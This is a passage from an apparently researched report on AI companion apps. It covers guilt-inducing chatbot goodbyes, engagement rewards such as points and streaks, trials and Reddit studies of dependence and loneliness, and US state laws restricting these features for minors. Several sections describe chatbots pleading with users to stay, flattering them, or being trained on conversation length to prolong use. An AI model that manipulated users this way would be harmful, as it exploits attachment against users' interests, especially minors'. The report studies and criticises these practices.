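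None of these tests would prove what the company intended. Internal records could, for instance by showing that staff compared several farewells and chose the one that kept people in the conversation longest. The audit's results have been available to the makers of these apps since 2025, so repeating it now would show which of them have changed their characters' replies.

### The case for a sad goodbye

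A fair defence of these replies is that they are fiction. Lovers in novels beg each other to stay, and someone who chooses a possessive character may feel cheated if the character answers "Goodbye and take care". De Freitas himself notes that people often say goodbye ten times before they leave. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark for unhealthy chatbot behaviour, counts guilt-inducing lines such as "I thought you forgot about me" as engagement hooks, but partly allows for this defence with a separate rule for users who explicitly asked for a companion.

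The defence works best when the user chose the drama and is still playing along. It is weaker when they step out of the story to say they are logging off, because they are then telling the app what they want. Unlike a novel, the app can also respond when the user tries to leave.

Rödder (2026), in *AI Can’t Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One*, asked Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, whether charging for intimate relationships ties users more closely to the app. "If it helps you feel better – why not?" she replied. Kuyda, who stepped down as chief executive in early 2025 but still advises the company, accepts that founders are responsible for making users aware of the risks, and wants the industry to set its own standards with researchers' help. Her reply is a reasonable defence of a feature people enjoy, but it doesn't apply to Jessie's "one more thing", which kept people in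 the chat without making it more enjoyable.

A character can also express sadness without making it hard for the user to leave. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely heavily on companions, recommends that chatbots let conversations end naturally and show no jealousy, neediness or distress when users leave. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), which examines how people lose or leave their companions, found that clear endings chosen by users helped them find closure. For adults who enjoy the drama, makers could offer an opt-in setting in which the character pleads with them to stay but stops as soon as they say they really have to go.

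## Does heavy use turn into dependence? Trials and user studies

Points, flattery and pleading characters can lead people to use a chatbot more, but more use isn't necessarily harmful. Researchers have looked for harm in two main ways. Some randomly assign people to different chatbots, or to none, and measure how they feel a few weeks later. Others collect what people write online about being unable to stop. The online accounts are much more alarming, which is unsurprising because they come largely from people who think they have a problem, while the trials mostly follow ordinary people who chat for a few minutes a day.

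### Heavy use, dependence and addiction

Heavy use refers only to the amount of use. Someone who role-plays with a chatbot for four hours every Saturday and forgets about it until the next weekend is a heavy user, but may not be dependent. Someone who talks to a character for 20 minutes every night and can't sleep when the app is down spends less time on it, but shows a sign of emotional dependence, because stopping causes distress.

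Addiction is a stronger claim. It means that someone has lost control of a behaviour and continues despite the harm. The World Health Organization recognises gaming disorder on roughly these grounds, and the pattern typically has to last 12 months. Chatbot researchers often use the psychologist Mark Griffiths's six components of behavioural addiction, as Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) do in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*. The examples in the table are invented.

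| Component | Meaning | Example in a companion app |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | The activity dominates someone's thoughts and behaviour | Planning the next scene during a lesson |
| Mood change | They use it to alter how they feel | Opening the app after every argument |
| Tolerance | They need more of it for the same effect | Needing an hour of chat where ten minutes used to be enough |
| Withdrawal | They feel bad when they can't do it | Panicking during an outage |
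| Conflict | It interferes with the rest of their life | Losing sleep or missing deadlines |
| Relapse | They try to cut down and fail | Deleting and reinstalling the app every week |

Some of these signs are poor evidence of a disorder on their own. People also go running to improve their mood, and a good novel can dominate someone's thoughts for days. Conflict and relapse come closest to showing harm and loss of control.

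Chatbot addiction has no agreed definition or official diagnosis. In a 2025 critique, Víctor Ciudad-Fernández, Cora von Hammerstein and Joël Billieux questioned the idea of "ChatGPT addiction", arguing that there was too little evidence of negative consequences or impaired functioning. Shen and colleagues reply that failing to diagnose real problems also hurts people, and that their own data contain examples of the harm the critics found missing. Both sides have a point. A checklist designed for addictions will find signs of addiction in many absorbing hobbies, but someone who can't stop and is failing at school needs help whatever the problem is called.

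Reward mechanics make the checklist harder to apply. A user who is upset after missing a day might miss the character, or might only be annoyed about losing a 60-day streak. Both reactions would look like withdrawal on a questionnaire that measures only distress.

### Five minutes a day with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice). They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence (distress at separation and a feeling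 of needing the chatbot) and, separately, problematic use (excessive, compulsive use with negative consequences).

Participants who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, socialised less and scored higher for dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers allowed for their earlier scores. The link was strongest for dependence. But participants chose how long to stay beyond the required five minutes, and someone who is becoming attached to a chatbot tends to stay longer, so the result can't show that the extra time caused the dependence.

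The comparison between randomly assigned groups doesn't suggest a simple link between time and harm. People with the engaging voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, while people who typed spent 4.4 minutes, but the voice users were less dependent than typists who spent the same amount of time. This comparison slightly favors the engaging voice, because holding time constant leaves out any harm that came from the longer conversations.

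On average, participants were slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less at the end of the month than at the start. Fang and colleagues did not include a group that went without a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year might explain both changes. Dependence started low, at about 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

### When wanting outlasts liking

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking something (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the urge to seek it out). The two usually go together, but in an addiction they can separate. A gambler can feel driven to keep playing long after the games have stopped being fun.

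In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot that seeks a relationship can cause this separation. They made five versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, from cold and formal to very warm, using steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour by adding a pattern to its internal calculations or subtracting it. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed an interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomised whether people discussed emotional or political subjects, and whether the model could remember earlier chats.

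People's liking for the warm versions faded, but their wanting did not fade in the same way. In the first conversation, they rated the warm versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Separation distress, measured as sadness when the conversations ended, was 6 points higher with the warm versions, and it grew over the month. People who had used the warm versions were also about 6 points more interested in having an AI companion in future. Most of the growth in distress came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so some of it may have been ordinary regret that something was ending.

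Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment, and the warmest put some people off. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was a little less warm than the version that produced the most attachment.

Kirk and colleagues then sorted participants by how their own ratings changed over the month.

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting rose | 45.2% | 23.0% |
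| Wanting did not rise | 13.8% | 18.1% |

They treat the 23% who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less as showing signs of "dependency formation". That figure can't be taken as the share who became dependent, because everyone had to be placed in one of the four groups. This group presumably includes people whose ratings barely changed, and random variation alone would put a fair number of people in it.

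The difference between the randomly assigned groups is more informative. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more ended up wanting the chatbot more and liking it less. When the warm versions also discussed emotional subjects, as companion apps do, it was one more for every 11. This is reasonable evidence that a chatbot's manner can push people towards the early stages of dependence.

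Warmth had no detectable effect on participants' loneliness, depression, anxiety or general wellbeing over the month, so their attachment is not evidence of harm. People who discussed emotional subjects finished with very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations.

Neither trial involved heavy use by the standards of companion apps. Participants in the ChatGPT trial averaged about two and a half hours over the month, and those in the British trial spent at most about three and a half. At Character.AI's reported average of 80 minutes a day, a user would pass either total within three days.

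### A chatbot, a stranger or a sentence a day

In a trial at the University of British Columbia, the psychologist Ruo-Ning Li and her colleagues tested whether a chatbot can replace a person. They randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks: texting another first-year student they did not already know, texting a chatbot called Sam, or writing one sentence in a journal. The researchers designed Sam to be an ideal supportive friend that listened, validated feelings and checked in.

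The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted each other, and by about 2% both among those who texted Sam, a chatbot, and among those who kept a journal. According to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did. But students showed much less empathy towards Sam, and Li suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it. A simpler explanation is that another student can invite someone to a party.

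Petrova (2026) points out in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that the human pairs had a slight advantage because they met briefly in person before texting. Most of the students also weren't very lonely to begin with, so the result may not hold for isolated people.

A third of the students with human partners swapped contact details, but very few of those with Sam kept chatting once the study ended. Two weeks of daily conversation with a very supportive chatbot evidently didn't form a habit in most of them. Sam had no streaks or levels, and it would be useful to know whether these would have kept more students chatting.

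### Relief that may not last

Chatbots seem to make people feel better for a while. Students in the Canadian trial were in a less negative mood after texting Sam than after journaling. In the British trial, people felt better after talking to the warm versions than after talking to the cold ones, although the difference was only 2.5 points out of 100 and shrank over the month.

The main early evidence that chatbots relieve loneliness is *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). A comment in Stanford Social Innovation Review describes the relief as on a par with that from interacting with another person. This need not contradict the Canadian result, because a conversation can relieve loneliness that evening without making someone less lonely a fortnight later.

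Older or isolated people may benefit more than students. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) mentions a New York pilot programme in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness. Without a comparison group, it is hard to know how much of that was due to the chatbot. Elizabeth Dunn, senior author on the Canadian trial, also thinks AI companions could be valuable to people with few chances to socialise.

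Some teenagers describe benefits that a loneliness scale would not measure. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* paraphrases some of their accounts. After practising with a chatbot, one teenager gained the confidence to tell a crush how they felt. Another tried out different pronouns in a chat before using them with people. When apps barred minors, some felt they had lost something that helped them cope.

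### Accounts from people who struggle to stop

Shen and colleagues analysed 334 posts and comments from 14 Reddit communities in which people described their own addictive use of chatbots, and identified three types. The most common was "Escapist Roleplay" (125 cases), in which people become absorbed in fictional worlds they create with the chatbot. In "Pseudosocial Companion" (86 cases), they become attached to a character as a partner or friend. In "Epistemic Rabbit Hole" (13 cases), they can't stop asking questions. The researchers trace all three to what they call the "AI Genie" phenomenon, in which users can get exactly what they want with almost no effort.

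Among the 197 accounts that mentioned symptoms, 55% described salience, 32% conflict, 23% relapse and 19% withdrawal. One person reported that only AI chats excited them and that doing anything else made their chest hurt. Shen and colleagues did not find tolerance in the usual sense of needing more and more time. Some users mentioned spending longer, but more often users described opening more chats or relying on chatbots for more things. The researchers compare this with earlier research on gamers, who rarely described tolerance as needing more hours and instead talked about wanting new items, status or story outcomes. If tolerance works that way in companion apps, levels that keep unlocking new content would give users with growing tolerance what they want.

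The methods that helped people stop seemed to vary with the type of dependence. Simply trying to break the habit helped in 13 cases and failed in 15. People absorbed in role play did better with substitutes such as writing stories, drawing or new hobbies, which helped in 18 of 19 cases. Trying to build real friendships helped all four people attached to a companion who did so, but none of the three role-players. These numbers are tiny, but it makes sense that people who miss a story would need different help from those who miss a partner.

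The second study of this kind is much larger. Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Frictionless Love*, took 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities, extracted 8,207 interactions with AI companions and sorted them into ten roles, such as soulmate, coach and guardian. They inferred signs of addiction from the text. Romantic partners were often associated with mood change (38%) and strong attachment (15%). Disruption to daily life was more common with coaches (25%) and guardians (19%), which is surprising, since those roles sound healthier. This may be because people whose lives are already in disorder are more likely to look for a coach.

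The third study, published in September 2026, paraphrases teenagers' accounts. It covers 3,930 posts that seemed to come from people aged 13 to 17. One writer was giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people to use a chatbot almost every day. Another woke to find the site unavailable and had a panic attack. A third kept renewing a subscription because losing access felt unbearable, which shows how attachment can turn into revenue. Some knew the character wasn't real but still felt guilty about pursuing someone at school.

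### Why posts can't give rates

All three studies are good evidence that some people suffer, but they can't show how many. Shen and colleagues searched for posts about addiction and kept only those in which people described having the problem themselves, so everyone in their sample was a case. A few hundred posts could mean that there are only a few hundred dependent users, or that there are far more who never wrote about it.

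The other two samples were broader, but still far from typical. Agarwal and colleagues collected 62% of their posts from a single Replika forum. From the Character.AI forum, they took only posts that other readers had scored highly, which tends to favour dramatic stories. The study of teenagers began with 895,600 posts and favoured those that combined words for attachment, overuse and distress. It also used a language model to guess the writers' ages. In a test, 95% of the posts the model labelled as relevant to teenagers were relevant, but it missed about a quarter of the relevant posts. The researchers say their results are not an estimate of prevalence or a clinical assessment, and can't establish causes.

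Reddit has few posts from people who used an AI companion happily for a year and then lost interest, because they have little reason to write about it. To estimate how common dependence is, researchers would need to survey a random sample of an app's users, including those who had stopped.

### Loneliness as cause and effect

Most surveys, like the Gallup survey of young people, can't show whether loneliness is a cause or an effect of using chatbots for company. PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) describes a Stanford study of more than 1,000 Character.AI users, in which people with few social ties who used the app for companionship had lower wellbeing. Having few social ties could easily explain both why they turned to the app and why their wellbeing was lower.

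Following the same people over time gives a better idea of what came first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. According to Hedrih (2026), loneliness led people to seek companionship from chatbots, and this use may in turn have made them lonelier. If so, each could increase the other. But the researchers did not control who used a chatbot, so some other change in people's lives may explain the link.

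The strongest evidence that chatbots can cause loneliness comes from a French trial by Fréget, Reshef and Senik, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (2026). They asked one group of adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. Osmonbekov reports 12,365 participants, split about equally between the groups. The AI group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the control group. They also ate more dinners alone and spent less time with friends and family, even though they found the conversations pleasant. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that the conversations may sometimes prolong brooding and leave people slightly less inclined to go out or call somebody.

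A trial that reduced AI use fits this result. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day, and enforced this by blocking more than 30 assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations in the two-week group relative to the one-day group, which on a normal distribution would move an average person to about the 46th percentile for loneliness. The two-week group also met more people in person, and some asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have put to a chatbot. Among the 442 people who answered a survey two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness persisted, at 0.16 standard deviations.

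Most participants used ChatGPT for practical tasks, so the trial isn't about companionship, but it offers some evidence on dependence. Giving up AI for two weeks had no significant effect on participants' emotional state, so the average user showed little sign of withdrawal. The benefit was also no greater for people who used ChatGPT for more minutes a day, though it was greater for those who had been using it for longer. However, everyone had agreed to stop for $40 a week, and people who couldn't bear to give up a chatbot probably wouldn't have signed up.

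Other trials found no effect on loneliness. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises one in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games for 21 days. The groups showed no overall difference in loneliness or human relationships, but the trial may have been too small to detect one. With about 90 people in each group, the margin of error is roughly 0.3 standard deviations before adjusting for earlier scores, three times the effect that Zhao and colleagues found. The British trial was large enough, but it mainly compared warm chatbots with cold ones, so it can't show how using a chatbot compares with not using one.

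Loneliness is unlikely to explain the whole link, because researchers in France and the United States chose at random who used AI. But the effects of a few weeks' use look small for the average person where their size is known. The trials also provide more evidence about loneliness than about dependence. A man who eats alone more often because of a chatbot may be worse off, but he isn't dependent on it if he could stop without minding.

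Heavy use may still lead to dependence in a small group. A trial that reports averages could easily miss a severe effect on one user in a hundred, and those users may be the ones who post on Reddit.

### A trial of points and streaks

None of these studies separates the effects of points, levels or streaks from those of the conversation itself. The trials varied the chatbot's voice, warmth, memory or subject, or whether people used AI at all. From users' own accounts of their use, Shen and colleagues single out customisation, multiple chats, agreeableness, instant answers and emotional pressure from human-like characters. They give the example of Character.AI's account-deletion message, which warned users that they would lose "the love that we shared" along with their likes and messages. The only streak they mention is a run of days without chatbots, which a person trying to quit thought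 had ended when they woke from a dream.

Hiding the level bar from some users would show whether it makes people chat more. To find out whether it makes them dependent, researchers would need a longer and more careful trial. They could recruit adults who are new to a companion app and randomly assign them to one of four versions, all running on the same model:

| | Warm character | Neutral character |
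|---|---|---|
| **Points, levels and streaks** | Version A | Version B |
| **No points, levels or streaks** | Version C | Version D |

Comparing A and B with C and D would show the effect of the reward mechanics, and comparing A and C with B and D would show the effect of warmth. The results might also show whether points do more harm when they come with a character the user cares about.

People without points would still need coins, because otherwise they would have fewer outfits and features, and the trial would partly measure the effect of that difference. On a fixed day each week, the app could give them the average number of coins that other users earn, whether or not they had opened it. It could also unlock new content for them by date instead of by level. Both groups would then receive much the same things, but only the group with points would have to keep chatting to get them.

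The trial should last at least six months, to give streaks time to grow. Each month, researchers could use the scales for dependence and problematic use from the ChatGPT trial and ask about sleep, spending and time with other people. At the end, they could pay everyone to take a week off, with streaks frozen so that nobody lost their count. If people in the groups with points were more distressed during that week or more likely to return early, that would suggest the mechanics had increased dependence as well as use.

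Such a trial would need many participants because dependence is probably uncommon. If 2% of people without points became dependent, compared with 3% of those with them, the trial would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing whether points have a larger effect with a warm character would take roughly four times as many people, assuming the extra effect was as large as the effect of points itself. A trial of that size is beyond most university budgets, but it would involve only a tiny share of Character.AI's 20 million monthly users.

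As with pleading characters, a company could avoid the ethical problem of adding points and streaks by removing them from randomly chosen existing users instead. Some would be annoyed to lose a long streak, so researchers would have to wait a few months for that to pass before comparing them with users who kept the features.

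## Laws that restrict rewards and engagement design

American states have begun to regulate companion chatbots without waiting for experiments on points and streaks. In *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026), Tobey, Carr and Atleson counted 12 states with such laws, three already in force and nine due to start in 2027. All 12 require makers to disclose that users are talking to an AI and to respond to signs of suicidal thinking. Only some restrict rewards, and their wording varies so much that a feature could be legal in one state and illegal in another.

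### The clause California dropped

The original version of California's SB 243, written by State Senator Steve Padilla, would have required makers to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from giving rewards "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions". The two phrases roughly describe variable-interval and variable-ratio schedules in plain English. The same clause protected users of all ages and also covered encouraging "increased engagement, usage, or response rates", which is much broader than random rewards.

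The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that April, quotes supporters and opponents of the clause on variable rewards. The state's paediatricians supported it, arguing that companies had long used such rewards to increase engagement, often at the expense of mental health. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, called the clause an unconstitutional restriction on speech and doubted that chatbot addiction was serious enough to justify stopping everyone, "especially adults", from using chatbots with these rewards.

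The California Senate passed SB 243 by 28 votes to 5, and the bill still contained a clause restricting rewards in July. In *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection interpreted the clause as also covering emotional cues, such as unprompted messages that say "I miss you". The version the governor signed on 13 October, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), does not contain the clause.

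Both analyses predate the cut, so they can't explain it, but they show what opponents wanted. TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups objected to the definition of a companion chatbot, the cost of audits and reports, and users' right to sue. The parts of their letter quoted in the July analysis don't mention rewards. The final law dropped the audits but kept the right to sue. The EFF had criticized the rewards clause itself, but by July it was no longer listed as an opponent.

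Lawmakers may have given up the clause in a private bargain, or they may have feared losing in court. According to the April analysis, courts had already blocked two of California's laws on children's use of the internet, including one on addictive feeds.

The signed law requires that users known to be minors get a reminder to take a break every three hours during continuous use. Someone who chatted for 80 minutes a day, the average Character.AI reported in 2025, would never get one.

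### Three ways to word a ban

Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (Oregon Legislative Assembly, 2026), enacted in March 2026, requires makers to take reasonable measures to stop a companion from giving minors "a system of rewards or affirmations", on "a variable schedule or otherwise", if the purpose is to reinforce behaviour or maximise time spent. The words "or otherwise" extend the clause to fixed rewards, and "affirmations" extends it to praise. Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes the clause as covering "variable rewards", which is narrower than the text.

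The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 1185* (2026) and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Conversational AI Services Act* (2026) use a second wording, which is almost identical in both. They would bar companies from giving minors "points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals" with the intent to increase engagement. The federal bill, from Representative Mariannette Miller-Meeks, has no clause overriding stricter state laws.

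Nebraska enacted a different bill, LB 525. In *AI Chatbot Companions*, Protzmann writes that this law and those of Oregon, Idaho, Iowa and Georgia have provisions against rewards and affirmation designed to maximise engagement. Protzmann describes the five laws together, without showing how far each one goes, and a streak might be legal under one and illegal under another.

Washington's HB 2225, also signed in March 2026, lists eight "manipulative engagement techniques" that makers must take reasonable measures to prevent when the user is a minor. These include excessive praise designed to foster attachment or prolong use, statements that discourage breaks, and requests for purchases framed as necessary to keep the relationship going. Most of the techniques are things a character might say, and the list doesn't mention points, coins or schedules. That focus reflects an earlier version of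 the bill, the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), which opens with the finding that chatbots can imitate empathy and affection in ways that social media and video games can't.

### Four mechanics under four wordings

Suppose a companion app offers four features to a user it knows is 15. It gives 50 coins for each daily login, sells random card draws for coins, counts consecutive days of use, and has the character warmly praise the user for staying past an hour. The table gives one reading of each law, but courts could read them differently.

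| Mechanic | California's dropped clause | Oregon | Nebraska and federal bills | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed daily gift | Possibly, as encouraging more use | Probably covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Random card draw | Probably covered | Probably covered | Unclear | Covered only if the character says the relationship depends on buying it |
| Streak | Possibly, as encouraging more use | Covered if the count is a "reward" | Not covered | The count escapes, but a message urging the user to return may not |
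| Praise for staying | Probably covered, as encouraging more use | Covered if meant to prolong use | Probably not covered | Covered if excessive and designed to prolong use |

A ban on rewards at "unpredictable intervals" may not cover the card draw, although it is the feature most like a slot machine. A user who makes ten draws in a minute gets ten cards, exactly when expected, and only their value is uncertain. A maker could argue that the intervals are therefore predictable, but a court might answer that the real reward is the rare card, which arrives at unpredictable intervals. Ani's romance meter raises a similar problem, since it scores each exchange but varies the number of points. Lawmakers could close the gap by extending the ban to rewards of unpredictable value.

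Streaks and fixed gifts fall outside the Nebraska and federal wording much more clearly. A maker could comply fully by replacing minors' card draws with a login gift that grows every day, which would still reward them for coming back. This change may even suit the maker if random rewards mainly lengthen visits, as they did for the runners in Hong Kong.

Oregon's clause restricts what the "artificial intelligence companion" delivers, and the law defines the companion separately from the platform it runs on. If a user receives coins on a login screen before the character has said anything, the maker could argue that the platform gave them. That argument may not succeed, since the law defines a companion as a whole "system", but the Nebraska and federal bills avoid it by restricting the operator directly.

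Oregon exempts software that operates solely for education, which would probably protect Duolingo's streaks. That makes sense if streaks are justified by a goal the learner has chosen. The federal bill exempts chatbots that are features of apps whose main purpose isn't conversation. Zhu's game Bside, which deliberately keeps chat in the background, could qualify for that exemption and still give out random rewards.

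### Goodbyes and trained behaviour

Oregon and Washington also restrict how a character answers a minor who wants to leave. Both states bar simulated distress, loneliness or abandonment, and Oregon also bars other attempts to arouse guilt or sympathy. This would cover lines such as "I exist solely for you, remember?"

A ban on expressing distress fits the experiments on goodbyes less well. Chatbots' claims of hurt made people more inclined to quit the app, so makers already have a commercial reason to avoid them. The more effective "one more thing" reply, which promises a message or selfie, expresses no distress. Washington's ban on discouraging breaks might cover it. In Oregon, a lawyer would have to argue that the promised message or selfie was part of a system of rewards. A simpler rule would require the chatbot to accept a goodbye and stop.

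None of the four wordings directly restricts training a model on conversation length, as Chai did with the model that chose its chatbot's replies. The Oregon clause depends on purpose, so a company could say it never intended the praise its model learned to give. Washington's rule on goodbyes avoids this weakness because it covers simulated distress whether or not anyone designed it. But it requires companies to take only "reasonable measures", which could mean testing a model's goodbyes before release and retraining the model if they include pleas to stay.

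### California tries a time limit

In 2026, California enacted another chatbot law by Padilla, SB 1119. The Senate passed the bill 39–0 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119 (Padilla)*, 2026), and the governor signed it on 10 September. The law sets time limits on minors' use of chatbots, requires safety plans and makes operators alert parents when they detect a threat of self-harm (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026). OpenAI supported the bill.

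A time limit avoids most of the difficulties with wording. Nobody has to decide whether a streak is a reward or what the maker intended, because the limit applies regardless of what kept the child talking. But it is also cruder. Unless the rules distinguish between uses, it treats an hour of homework help the same as an hour of romantic conversation. Like a timed warning, a limit on each session would do little about frequent short visits.

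On the same day, the governor signed a social media law that names particular features. Platforms must stop offering tools such as infinite scroll and autoplay to users under 16, or keep those users off entirely. A chatbot law could name streaks and card draws in the same way. Makers would know exactly what to remove, but they could replace it with a feature the law didn't name.

### New York targets the relationship

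The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), signed on 28 October 2026, is much broader. It lists 12 "unsafe AI companion features" that companies may not offer minors. The chatbot can't suggest that it is human or has feelings, imply a personal relationship with the user, flatter them or ask unprompted questions about their emotions. It also can't use personal information that a minor shared more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session.

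One of the 12 items on the list deals directly with engagement. It covers outputs that "optimize user engagement that supersede the covered AI companion's safety guardrails". The clause is badly written, but it seems to apply only when optimizing for engagement overrides a safety rule. On that reading, it would cover little at a company with few safety rules. It doesn't cover ordinary coins, streaks or card draws, and the rest of the list doesn't mention them.

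The other clauses may still affect reward mechanics. Replika presents its levels as a measure of how well the character knows the user, which could imply a personal relationship. The flattery clause would cover praise for staying, without proof of the praise's purpose. The attorney general can also extend the law to features that simulate companionship, which might include affection scores. Extending it to a points system unconnected to any relationship would be harder.

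The law also covers almost any generative chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive answers, not just companion apps. It exempts customer service, internal business use and some narrow tools, but not education. Lily, the animated character that Duolingo subscribers can call, might break the rule against seeming to be a living character, but the streak that brings learners back would remain legal.

The New York bill's text sets a start date of 1 January 2027. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), an Associated Press report, and LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* give the same date. A blog post, Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), mentions a news report that gave 1 June 2027. It also notes that the governor's press release promised the rules only "in the coming months" and that an approval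 memo accompanied the bill. January is much better supported, but the date could change because New York governors often sign bills after agreeing with legislators to amend them the following year.

### Who is protected and who can sue

The rewards clauses that survived protect only minors. They differ in how much a company must know about a user's age and in who can sue it.

| Law or bill | When a user counts as a minor | Who can act | Money at stake | Start |
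|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | The operator knows | Injured users | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | January 2026 |
| Oregon SB 1546 | The operator knows or has reason to believe it | Injured users | Same as California | January 2027 |
| Washington HB 2225 | The operator knows, or aims the chatbot at minors | Users, through consumer protection law | No fixed sum in the chatbot law | January 2027 |
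| New York S9051B | The operator knows, but must check everyone's age before offering the listed features | Attorney general | Up to $25,000 per violation | January 2027 |
| Nebraska LB 1185, as introduced | The operator knows or is reasonably certain | Attorney general | At least $1,000 per violation, up to $500,000 per operator | July 2027 |
| Federal bill | The operator knows or is reasonably certain | Federal Trade Commission | Penalties under its existing law | One year after enactment |

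Georgia's law, which takes effect in July 2027, allows civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each knowing violation, according to Protzmann. Tobey and colleagues explain that Connecticut's law, unlike the others, bars a company from offering a companion chatbot to minors if it could reasonably foresee that the chatbot was capable of certain harmful interactions.

Nebraska's bill would have capped a company's penalties at $500,000, or $50 per violation for a company that committed 10,000 violations. Without the cap, that company would have owed at least $10 million. The cap is less than 3% of the $18.8 million that Talkie and Xingye brought in during nine months of 2025. In New York, 10,000 violations could cost a company up to $250 million.

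The right to sue may matter less for rewards than the $1,000 figure suggests, because an Oregon user must first show a loss of money or property, or some other injury. A family whose child spent $200 on card draws could show a financial loss, but a child who only opened the app every day to keep a streak would have a much weaker claim and might not see a reason to sue. State attorneys general can act without waiting for an injured customer, but they have many other things to investigate.

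### Vague terms and proof of intent

Industry groups' most persistent complaint is that they can't tell what the laws cover. TechNet's coalition asked whether a chatbot that runs a mock job interview meets a user's "social needs", a phrase in California's definition. The Assembly committee replied in an analysis that social needs meant belonging, as in friendship, romance and family, and that a mock interview would not normally count. That answer is reasonable, but the law does not include it.

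The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, which opposes an earlier draft of the New York legislation, calls the engagement clause "vague and circular" and points out that a helpful answer can also keep people using a product. Legislators later removed some provisions it criticized, including those allowing private lawsuits and banning words such as "I" and "me", but kept the engagement clause. Gluck, a policy analyst who represents no company in the matter, also told the Associated Press that several of New York's categories were broadly worded or undefined. Rules from the attorney general could help clarify them, and Colorado's attorney general has already proposed rules for that state's law.

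The precise wording of the Nebraska and federal bills makes it fairly clear what a company must avoid, but also how it could get around the bans.

These bills also require proof that the company intended to increase engagement. For coins and streaks, this may not be difficult to prove. A daily gift has few purposes other than bringing people back, and a company that tests one will usually have recorded its effect on retention. Duolingo has published such results. Investigators who obtained similar records from a companion app would have good evidence of intent.

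Intent is much harder to prove for what a character says, because a model can learn to praise users without anyone asking for it. Lawmakers could instead cover rewards that a company knows, or should know, increase use, but they would need a further test to keep the law from being too broad, since people also spend longer with a chatbot that has become more useful. The test could be whether the feature causes harm, or whether users can easily turn it off.

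### Free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution may be a greater obstacle than vagueness. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, courts are most sceptical of laws that restrict speech because of its content. They uphold such a law only if it serves a compelling government interest by the least restrictive means, and they apply an easier test to content-neutral laws.

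Rules about rewards such as coins look easier to defend against a free-speech challenge than rules about what a chatbot says. An official can check whether an app gives random rewards without reading any of the chatbot's replies, and a coin balance may not count as speech. To enforce a ban on flattery or personal opinions, someone has to judge the content of each reply. New York's law is therefore more vulnerable than the Nebraska wording, even though it probably addresses more of what makes people attached to chatbots.

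A state would also need evidence. The paediatricians could draw on experience with other technologies, but the best evidence on dependence concerns a chatbot's warmth, not its points or streaks. States could have strong legal grounds for regulating points and streaks even though these are the mechanics they know least about.

Limiting the clauses to minors addresses the EFF's point about adults but doesn't remove the constitutional problem, since in 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children.

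### Age checks

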